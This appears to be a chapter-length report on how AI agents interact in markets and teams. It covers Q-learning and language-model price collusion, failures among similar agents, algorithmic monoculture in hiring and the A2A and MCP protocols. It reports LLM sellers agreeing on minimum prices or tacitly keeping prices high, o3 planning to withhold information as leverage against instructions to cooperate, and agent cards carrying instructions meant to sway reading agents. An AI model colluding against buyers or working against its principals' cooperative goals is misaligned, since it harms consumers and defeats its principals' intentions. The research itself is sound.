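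The order of the prices fits the theory, but the gaps are much larger than the 5% in the worked example. Retailers also differ in other ways, and some may have customers who seldom compare prices. Brown and MacKay checked shipping and distribution costs by comparing packs that differ only in the number of tablets, and concluded that these costs were not the main cause of the gaps. They then fitted a model of the market to the data and estimated that unequal technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. This estimate relies on the model because nobody has observed the same retailers with equal speeds.

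### Programs that learn to collude

People chose the rules in the examples so far. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) showed that programs can also learn to keep prices high without instructions to do so. They simulated a market with two sellers that used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

A Q-learning seller keeps a table of estimates. For each pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged in the last round, the table shows how much profit the seller can expect in the long run from each price it could charge next. The seller usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. After each round, it corrects the estimate it has just used:

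$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the previous pair of prices, $p$ is the price just charged, $\pi$ is the resulting profit and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one round can move the estimate, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, with $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$.

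Because the formula counts future profit, it gives a low estimate to a price cut that provokes the rival. Suppose the two shops in the worked example both charge the cartel price of 1 and earn 0.5 each. If one cuts its price to 0.75, it earns 0.563 in that round, a gain of 0.063. But if two rounds at the competitive price follow, it earns 0.056 less in each than at the cartel price, so the cut leaves it worse off overall. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of punishment can sustain cooperation.

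High prices alone don't prove that the programs have learned this. Calvano and colleagues therefore let the programs learn until their choices stopped changing, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other lowered its price in response, and both returned to the high price over several rounds. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated this test with another pair of Q-learning programs.

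Economists dispute what such results mean, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises several objections. Two groups of researchers found that programs can get stuck at high prices simply because they have not explored enough to learn that undercutting is profitable. Another group found that prices can become competitive when a program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. A stuck program harms buyers as much as a colluding one, but a rival could end the high price by undercutting it.

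It is also doubtful that many firms would use Q-learning, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Results for more modern learning methods vary. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found less collusion with some of them, depending on how they explore. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), however, programs based on neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning in some runs.

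The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied places with two competing stations and found that profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the programs had learned to collude, margins would be expected to follow this pattern, because collusion requires both programs. Brown and MacKay point out that the result would also fit their model of two programs committed to responding to each other, which requires no collusion. The result fits their model of unequal speed less well, because that model predicts a rise even if only one station adopts faster software. Stations also choose when to adopt, so local conditions might have influenced both the choice and the margins. The study compared stations with and without software, so it does not show that both stations need the same program.

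### Language models as sellers

Language models need no special training to set prices, so they avoid one of the practical obstacles to using Q-learning. Some firms have begun to use them. Delta Airlines, for example, has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds. The instructions did not mention collusion, and the agents could not exchange messages. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' combined profit, was about 1.93.

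Agents set prices above the competitive level with both prompts the researchers tried. When the researchers told the agents that undercutting usually increases sales, prices averaged 1.69. When they instead repeated that the agents should not undermine profitability, prices were substantially higher, and combined profits came close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers tried the second prompt with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. High prices had thus persisted through two years of progress in models, although GPT-5.2 is no longer current either.

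Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those expressed a wish to avoid one. To test whether this wish affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and resumed the run. The agent then set higher prices than it had originally. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices over several rounds, much like the Q-learning programs.

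The Anthropic report from 2026 that describes the fight over three programming languages also includes a pricing game with three to eight agents. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each was to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board, and Anthropic describes this as collusion too. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competition can also lead sellers with equal costs to the same price.

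Economists usually expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows. Keppo and colleagues tested this with copies of a small open version of DeepSeek-R1. They report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five, but all of these percentages use the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates that the competitive price with four sellers in the same market is only 1.33. The agents' average price of 1.63 was therefore about 23% above it, roughly the same margin as with two sellers, although four sellers took almost three times as long to settle. Five sellers never settled within 1,000 rounds.

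In one experiment, a direct instruction not to collude lowered the price that two GPT-5-mini agents charged from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, barely above cost. But in *Institutional AI* (2026), in which pairs of models chose how much of two products to sell, outside enforcement reduced collusion and a ban in the prompt did not.

### Does mixing weaken collusion?

If sellers keep prices high by anticipating each other's responses, differences between their programs should make high prices harder to sustain. A failure to collude is a coordination failure for the sellers, who could all have earned more, but it normally means lower prices for buyers.

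Studies of reinforcement learning mostly support this expectation. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that two newer learning methods, PPO and DQN, set prices closer to the competitive level than Q-learning did, and that pairing PPO with DQN reduced collusion further. Among Q-learning sellers, those with higher learning rates earned more than those with lower rates. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which DQN exploited a slower Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. In these cases, the difference between the programs led one to do better than the other, whereas similar programs might have colluded.

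Keppo and colleagues paired their DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning program. The two never settled on a stable price, and the lower of their final prices was only 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the program kept learning. Using the lower price exaggerates how far prices fell. The Q-learning program had also trained only with another Q-learning program, much as the Hanabi agents had learned private codes with their partners before meeting a stranger. Training with more varied partners might have made it better at colluding.

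Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion is fragile when two language-model agents differ in patience. They told some agents to value future profit and others to care only about the current round. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, two impatient ones charged about the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged 10% more. The two uniform pairs average 11% more, so mixing itself made almost no difference. With GPT-5-mini, the uniform pairs charged 57% more and 29% less than the competitive price, an average of 14% more. The mixed pair charged 36% more, so mixing raised the price above that average.

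Two of their other comparisons are harder to interpret. When only one agent could see its rival's past prices, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. The researchers did not test a pair in which neither agent could see them, so the drop may be due more to the lack of information than to the inequality. A larger and a smaller version of the model reached almost the same price as two copies of the larger one, but took more than twice as long to get there.

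Lee tested mixing most thoroughly, in September 2026, with four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four sellers that could not communicate. Lee ran it with four copies of each model, with two copies each of every pair of models, and with one copy of all four. Each combination played 20 games of 200 rounds. The degree of collusion is

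$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the sellers' average profit, $\pi^N$ their profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ their profit at the monopoly price. A score of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

A second score measures how well buyers do, with 0 for the monopoly price and 1 for the competitive price. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the uniform markets that use the same models.

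| Mixed market | Collusion, uniform average | Collusion, mixed | Difference | Buyers, uniform average | Buyers, mixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | +0.16 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Gemini, DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | +0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| Claude, DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 0.49 | 0.69 | +0.20 |
| Gemini, GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | +0.06 | −0.15 | 0.15 | +0.30 |
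| Claude, GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.36 | 0.05 | 0.85 | +0.80 |
| GPT, DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.33 | 0.91 | +0.58 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.38 | 0.17 | 0.94 | +0.77 |

Across all markets, mixing models had no significant effect on collusion. It increased collusion in all three pairs that included Gemini and reduced it in the others, but most of these differences could be due to chance, and the one for Gemini and GPT changed sign between the two halves of the experiment. The clearest result came from the market with all four models, where collusion fell by almost the same amount in both halves. *Institutional AI* also found little overall difference, with pairs of models from different makers colluding about as much as pairs of copies.

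Buyers did better in six of the seven mixed markets than in the average uniform one. Lee doesn't make this comparison, and chance may explain the small differences, but several are large. Buyers could gain even where sellers' profits rose, because prices in some uniform markets had gone above the monopoly price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini games, every seller opened at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and the price stayed there. So many customers left that the sellers earned less than half what they would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT games, prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2. A market can therefore have a low collusion score because of a coordination failure that hurts both sellers and buyers.

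Lee attributes the pattern among the mixed markets to particular models. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both mostly stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds. Markets that included Gemini therefore tended to settle at a higher price. GPT never stopped adjusting its prices in response to its rivals. Only 11 of the 100 games that included GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Among the games without GPT, mixed markets settled almost as often as uniform ones (50 of 60 compared with 52 of 60), so GPT caused the instability.

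The seller that kept prices high earned less than its rival. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek earned clearly more. Gemini seldom responded to such undercutting once prices had settled, so the gap persisted. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts, and again the agent whose prompt favoured high prices charged more and earned less. In Brown and MacKay's model, too, the slow shop keeps the price high and the fast one gains more. Lee concludes that a competition regulator who looks for the firm that led prices up may find the one that gained least, and that the firm that gained most may never have raised a price.

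## When agents that are too similar fail together

In Lee's games, the Gemini copies got stuck at too high a price and did badly, largely because they were alike. A seller with a different habit would probably have undercut them. Similar agents can fail this way wherever they would do best by acting differently from one another. Such cases are the strongest reason not to blame coordination failures on differences in design.

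### Two robots and two charging bays

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives a simple example. Two robots stand between a charging bay on the left and one on the right. Each has to pick a bay without knowing the other's choice, and both can charge only if they pick different ones. If the first robot goes left with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, they succeed with probability

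$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

For identical robots, $p$ equals $q$, and the chance of success becomes $2p(1-p)$. This is zero if their program always makes the same choice, and it reaches its maximum of one half if the program picks each side with equal probability. Two robots succeed every time if one always goes left and the other always goes right.

Different habits help only if they happen to fit together. If two makers each choose a fixed direction by tossing a coin, half of all pairs of robots always succeed and half always collide. Robots that choose at random each time also collide half the time on average, but they can choose again after a collision, and only about one pair in 1,000 would collide ten times in a row.

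Randomness works less well in larger groups. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) show that if $N$ agents choose independently among $K$ targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right)$$

If each robot picks a bay at random, the chance that they all pick different bays is 50% for two robots and two bays, 3.8% for five of each, and 0.04% for ten of each. Spare bays raise the chance a lot, to 58% for five robots and 20 bays.

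### Language models that should differ

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tested 13 language models in games without communication and told each one that its partner was running the same model. A pair scored 1 for the best possible joint result, 0 for doing as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 for the worst possible joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly every kind of game. Three smaller Gemma models scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, although they did well enough in games where they had to match. Every model knew its partner was a copy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of being alike.

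In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) varied what models knew about their partner and found little effect on average. The effect may depend on the game, since models playing Cat and Dog did worse when they knew about their partner. In the paper's main experiment, 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and 301 people answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another player, and some for differing. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

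| Players | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Mixing models cut unwanted matches by two thirds, but it also cut wanted matches by about a quarter. Different models still agreed more often than people did. This is partly because models randomise poorly. They matched less often when the researchers had them list many valid answers and then pick one at random.

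### The same information, the same choice

Current models have this problem too. In November 2026, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine copies of a model one job each and one last chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the group completes

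$$\min(m,6) + \min(b,2)$$

jobs. Seven agents on A and two on B would complete eight, while nine on A complete only six.

An official status report still listed server A as broken, but the agents also saw a record of a job that A had just completed. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 treated A as working and sent almost every job there, so each group of nine completed about six jobs. An agent that went to B instead would have been certain to succeed, compared with a two-thirds chance at A. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents sent too many jobs to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 on average. Nine agents that each chose A independently with probability 74% would have averaged 7.4.

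The researchers then added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Each number appeared as often in one condition as in the other.

| Jobs completed, on average | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

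Sol sent almost the same share of all jobs to A whether the numbers were the same or different (160 and 158 of 216), so the gain came from agents in the same group no longer choosing alike. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and always chose A, and Luna nearly always chose A. Copies of one model can therefore spread out when their instructions differ, but only if the model uses the difference.

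Giving identical agents different role names may not stop them from making the same choices. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model collect balls that only one of them could take at a time. With the model's randomness turned off, the pair never finished the task, even when one copy was called Leader and the other Follower. Both went for the same ball and then corrected themselves in the same way. The researchers next had each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and take the part that fitted its role. Across all tests in this environment, agents using this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other's moves. Similarity helped here because agents that reason alike tend to arrive at the same division.

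### Conformity in larger groups

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which described the fight over three programming languages, also contains less controlled examples of conformity. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could exchange messages, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

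The largest failure involved a queue for a system with limited capacity. Agents wrote programs that requested places for their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Similarity may not be the main cause. An agent gains by sending requests more often whether or not the others are similar to it, so a mixed group might also have flooded the queue, and Anthropic reports no mixed group for comparison. Anthropic also expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

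Copies of an agent can specialise if they have time and a place to talk. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and came to focus on different kinds of flaws.

Larger uniform groups can also be more predictable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups of copies of the same model that met in random pairs. Each agent chose one of two words and scored points if its partner chose the same one. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 every time. With some other models and words, groups settled on the word that single agents had been less likely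 to choose.

Testing one agent, or even ten, may therefore not reveal what 1,000 copies will do. If the convention is a harmful bias, every large group of that model will end up with it. Groups of different models also diverged. Qwen groups and Phi groups chose "her" over "his", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups chose "his", although single agents had nearly the same preferences. Flint and colleagues tested only uniform groups of older models, so their results do not show whether mixing models would prevent a shared bias or only make it harder to agree.

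### Cooperation between similar agents

Similarity can help in a prisoner's dilemma, where two agents that always make the same choice cannot exploit each other. With the payoffs used earlier, they get 2 each by cooperating and 1 each by defecting. Suppose that an agent is about to cooperate and thinks that, if it defected instead, its partner would do the same with probability $b$. It would then expect

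$$b \times 1 + (1-b) \times 3 = 3 - 2b$$

from defecting, which is less than 2 if $b$ is greater than one half. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect against even a perfect copy.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to a similarity score between 0% and 100% in a single round of the game. Without a score, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. With one, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at scores of about 80% or higher. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. Two agents given the same score can therefore act in opposite ways.

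Some models also relied on meaningless scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said the score came from random coin tosses or dice. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Anyone who can make up a high score could exploit agents like these.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) avoids the philosophical dispute by moving the choice to the principals. Each principal submits a program that cooperates if its measured difference from the other program is no greater than a chosen threshold. Let mutual cooperation pay 3, mutual defection 1, and lone defection 4, leaving the other player with 0. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always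 cooperate. A principal that lowers its threshold to 0.9 makes its own program defect 20% of the time, but the gap of 0.1 also makes the other program defect 10% of the time. Its average payoff falls from 3 to

$$3 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.2 = 2.9$$

so neither principal has a reason to make its program less cooperative. This works only if the measurement is reliable. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and programs that learned against each other from a random start usually ended there unless they had first practised cooperating with copies. Cooperation of this kind need not benefit anyone else, as the copies that kept prices high in the pricing games showed.

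### The fund losses of August 2007

Agents can fail together even if different firms built them. This happened in August 2007 to several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares. They bought shares their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, so that movements of the whole market would roughly cancel out. They lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, although the market barely moved, and most lost more on the 9th. Prices partly recovered on the 10th. Press reports put the month's losses so far at 5% to 30% for some of the most consistently profitable funds.

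*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on unrelated investments such as mortgage debt. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses, which pushed prices further in the same direction. The funds whose holdings overlapped most with the first seller's lost the most. The quick rebound supports this explanation, because it suggests that the shares had not lost value.

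Khandani and Lo call their account tentative because they had no access to the funds' records and relied partly on simulating a simple strategy of the same type. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) added a second cause: firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell began temporarily withdrawing money from the market on 8 August. As in the flash crash of 2010, similar sellers did more harm because traders of a different kind had left.

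### One algorithm for every employer

Algorithmic monoculture, in which decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even without a crisis. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

Suppose there are three applicants and only one is good. An evaluator ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise the order is random. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available. This example produces the effect, though its numbers are invented.

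| Method | Each firm's chance of hiring the good applicant | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 44% | 88% |
| One uses the algorithm, one an evaluator | 50.5% with the algorithm, 40.5% with the evaluator | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both use it than when neither does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the first firm overlooks the good applicant, a second firm with the same ranking repeats the mistake, while one with its own evaluator assesses the applicant independently. The firms' combined result is best when only one uses the algorithm, because this combines the better method with an independent check.

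Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use even though the result is worse. In this example, that happens only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 76%. Above that, both firms gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Even so, a good applicant can still be rejected by every firm for the same wrong reason.

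### When variety protects and when it harms

Suppose ten agents each fail on 5% of days. If they are copies that fail on the same days, all ten fail together on 5% of days. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten trillion days, but at least one fails on 40% of days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

Variety therefore protects a system that can keep working when some agents fail, such as a market with many independent buyers, but even if the agents understand each other perfectly, it harms a system that stops when any one part fails, such as a program built from ten components. The mixed teams in ALEM roughly fit this pattern, since they tended to gain on base tasks and lost on coordination tasks. Where agents must follow one convention, variety adds the risk that they will follow different ones.

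When agents share a resource, similarity is harmful only if the option they all prefer runs out while another goes unused. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the number of jobs from nine to six, or allowed a second round, Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every job to server A, without any loss.

Theory also favours variety when agents compete for limited space. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a classic model in which people independently decide whether to visit a bar of limited size. Simple players can keep attendance near capacity if their strategies are varied and uncorrelated. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports an exception. Mixed groups of seven small, very old language models overloaded a resource more often than a uniform group when the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, and less often when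 it had more room. But the agents in the uniform group tossed separate coins, weighted to match the capacity, so they already had the independence that copies of a language model usually lack. When capacity was scarce, identical agents that learned from experience and could all move together had the worst results.

Differences between agents also have to affect whatever causes the failure if they are to prevent it. The funds of 2007 belonged to separate firms, but they held many of the same shares. Two copies of GPT-6.1 Sol with different numbers in their prompts may be safer on a shared server than two models from different makers that both prefer server A. A company that wants a backup for its agent would learn more by checking how often the two fail on the same cases than by checking who made them.

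## Shared protocols, identity and tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents with different designs can work together, but they need some things in common. Suppose a traveller's agent asks another company's booking agent for a flight. Each must be able to read the other's messages, and both must mean the same thing by "book", which could mean buying a ticket or only holding a seat. The booking agent needs to know whom the other agent acts for and how much it may spend. Both need to know when a deal becomes binding. They also need similar expectations about conduct, such as whether an agent may hold ten seats while it compares prices.

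An interoperability norm is a shared rule that settles any of these points. Existing protocols mostly specify how agents exchange messages and leave much of the rest to the companies involved.

### One task through A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardises how one agent hands work to another. It is designed for agents that cannot see each other's models, tools, memory or plans. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a short example in which a client asks for a flight. The example stops once the client has named the two cities, but the specification's general rules show how the task would continue.

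1. The client downloads the booking agent's card, a file at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, the ways to connect to it and how to log in.
2. The client picks the first connection method on the card that it supports and sends the message "Book me a flight".
3. The booking agent opens a task with its own ID, marks it "input required" and asks where the traveller wants to fly from and to.
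4. The client answers "From San Francisco to New York" and includes the task ID, so that the booking agent knows which request the answer belongs to.
5. While the booking agent works, the client can check the task's state now and then, keep a connection open for updates, or give an address where the agent can send them.
6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it is completed, the agent attaches the result, such as a ticket.

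Under the A2A Protocol, a finished task cannot restart, so a follow-up request becomes a new task. In an example from the protocol's *Life of a Task*, a client receives a picture of a sailboat and then asks for the boat to be red. The agent opens a new task and links it to the old one through a shared context ID. A change to a flight would work the same way. Keeping the tasks separate leaves a clear record of what the client originally asked for.

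The Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead connects an agent to its tools or data. The booking agent might use MCP to search a database of seats and call a payment service, but the traveller's agent would see none of this. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### What the two protocols leave open

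| What agents must share | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Settled, including the states of a task | Settled for requests to tools and their results |
| Meaning of terms | Open, unless both sides adopt an extension | Open beyond each tool's own description |
| Identity and authority | Optional ways to log in and sign cards; each agent sets its own access rules | Ways to give a client access to a server; what the principal wants done with that access stays open |
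| Commitments | Open | Open |
| Expected conduct | Mostly open, apart from technical and security rules | Mostly open, apart from technical and security rules |

A settled format can make a mismatch visible even when it doesn't prevent it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that an agent treats a request without a version number as coming from version 0.3, so an agent that supports only version 1.0 returns an error. The task fails, but the cause is clear to both sides. Knight Capital's servers had no such check when one of them applied an old meaning to a new signal.

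Differences in meaning are harder to detect. The three layers of the A2A specification cover data structures, operations and ways of connecting, although *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, credits A2A with a layer that gives agents a shared understanding of what they mean. None of the three layers defines what "deadline" means in a delivery contract. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use this word as an example of a field that two organisations can fill in correctly and still read differently. Neither agent receives an error, because each acts sensibly on its own reading.

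A2A's "input required" state helps if an agent notices that a request is ambiguous. The two copies of Grok 3 that read maze coordinates in opposite orders did not notice, so they would have had no reason to use it. Airlines could go further by agreeing on an A2A extension that defines "book" and "hold", and marking it as required on their agents' cards. An agent that did not support the extension would then get an error instead of buying a ticket by mistake.

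A card can also be misleading. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a valid signature helps show where a card came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. A correctly signed card can exaggerate the agent's skills or contain instructions meant to influence the agent that reads it.

A2A doesn't make an agent's promises binding either. The client can ask to cancel a task, but the other agent only has to try to do so, and A2A doesn't specify who pays if the cancellation fails. The protocol covers agents' conduct even less, and *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) found that none of its four official example extensions deals with governance.

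### The agent languages of the 1990s

In the 1990s, researchers tried to standardise more than the message format. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) labelled each message with its purpose, such as asking a question or stating a fact. A message could also include the name of its ontology, the vocabulary that defined its terms. A2A's core has no equivalent of either label. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry group, later published FIPA-ACL, a similar language that defined the meaning of each kind of message more formally.

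FIPA-ACL defined messages by the agents' mental states. To "inform" another agent of something, the sender had to believe it, intend the receiver to believe it too, and not think that the receiver already had a view on it. Honest people follow similar rules when they tell each other things, but a buyer's agent that reads "the goods are in stock" can't check what the seller's agent believes, so it can't tell whether that agent is following the standard.

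The computer scientist Munindar Singh made this criticism in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) and proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. Under his proposal, a seller's agent that says goods are in stock commits to that being true. If the goods never arrive, the buyer can show that the seller broke the commitment without having to know what the seller's agent believed.

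The criticism still applies to language models. Their written reasoning gives a partial and possibly inaccurate view of how they reach decisions, and companies have little reason to show it to competitors. A standard that required agents to negotiate "in good faith" would be as hard to check as FIPA-ACL's rule about belief. A rule that an offer stays open for an hour is much easier to check, because the record shows whether the agent withdrew the offer within that time.

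*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* describes IBM's Agent Communication Protocol as a descendant of FIPA-ACL, with labels for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering an offer. IBM's protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. A2A messages can contain an offer, but the core format does not distinguish an offer from a casual suggestion.

### Can a protocol cover every situation?

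Davidson and colleagues argue against relying on fixed protocols because nobody can write one in advance that covers every situation agents might meet, or force it on agents that other people control. They conclude that agents will have to work out how to communicate as they go.

The first objection is correct, but a protocol can be useful without covering everything. A2A standardizes the predictable parts of an exchange and lets agents write the rest in ordinary language. Agents can also create new conventions when they need them. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a long-running experiment whose agents built a public contact page for agents outside it. They added files that other agents could read automatically, and changed their conventions when those conventions caused problems. This supports the case for flexible communication, although the agents produced another set of shared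 rules.

The strength of the second objection depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, a single organisation controls every agent and can impose any protocol. In the second, several organisations join a common system, such as a marketplace, whose operator can reject badly formed messages and suspend members that break the rules. In the third, the open internet, nobody has this power, and a company can only refuse to deal with agents that don't follow its preferred standard. Even a marketplace operator can enforce only what it can observe, and a correctly formed message can still contain a lie.

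### What explicit rules achieve

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether spelling out a procedure helps agents cooperate. Ten copies of one model played a 20-round game with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each of which needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request and send pieces at no cost, and the sender kept a copy. They were told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

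A simple program completed 204 tasks on average by requesting every missing piece, sending every piece others requested and submitting every finished task. The researchers then added these three rules to the models' prompts. In a separate test without the rules, they gave agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total, calculated from the reported gains.

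| Model | Original instructions | Explicit rules | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 10 | 7 |

The first column shows that a common format guarantees little. The agents could all read each other's messages, knew whom to ask and had the same goal, yet most of the models completed at most about half as many tasks as a three-rule program.

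The explicit rules doubled GPT-5 mini's result and nearly doubled those of o3 and DeepSeek-R1. But o3 still completed less than a third of what was possible, and the bonus helped it more than the rules did. In 39% of its private notes, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote anything like this.

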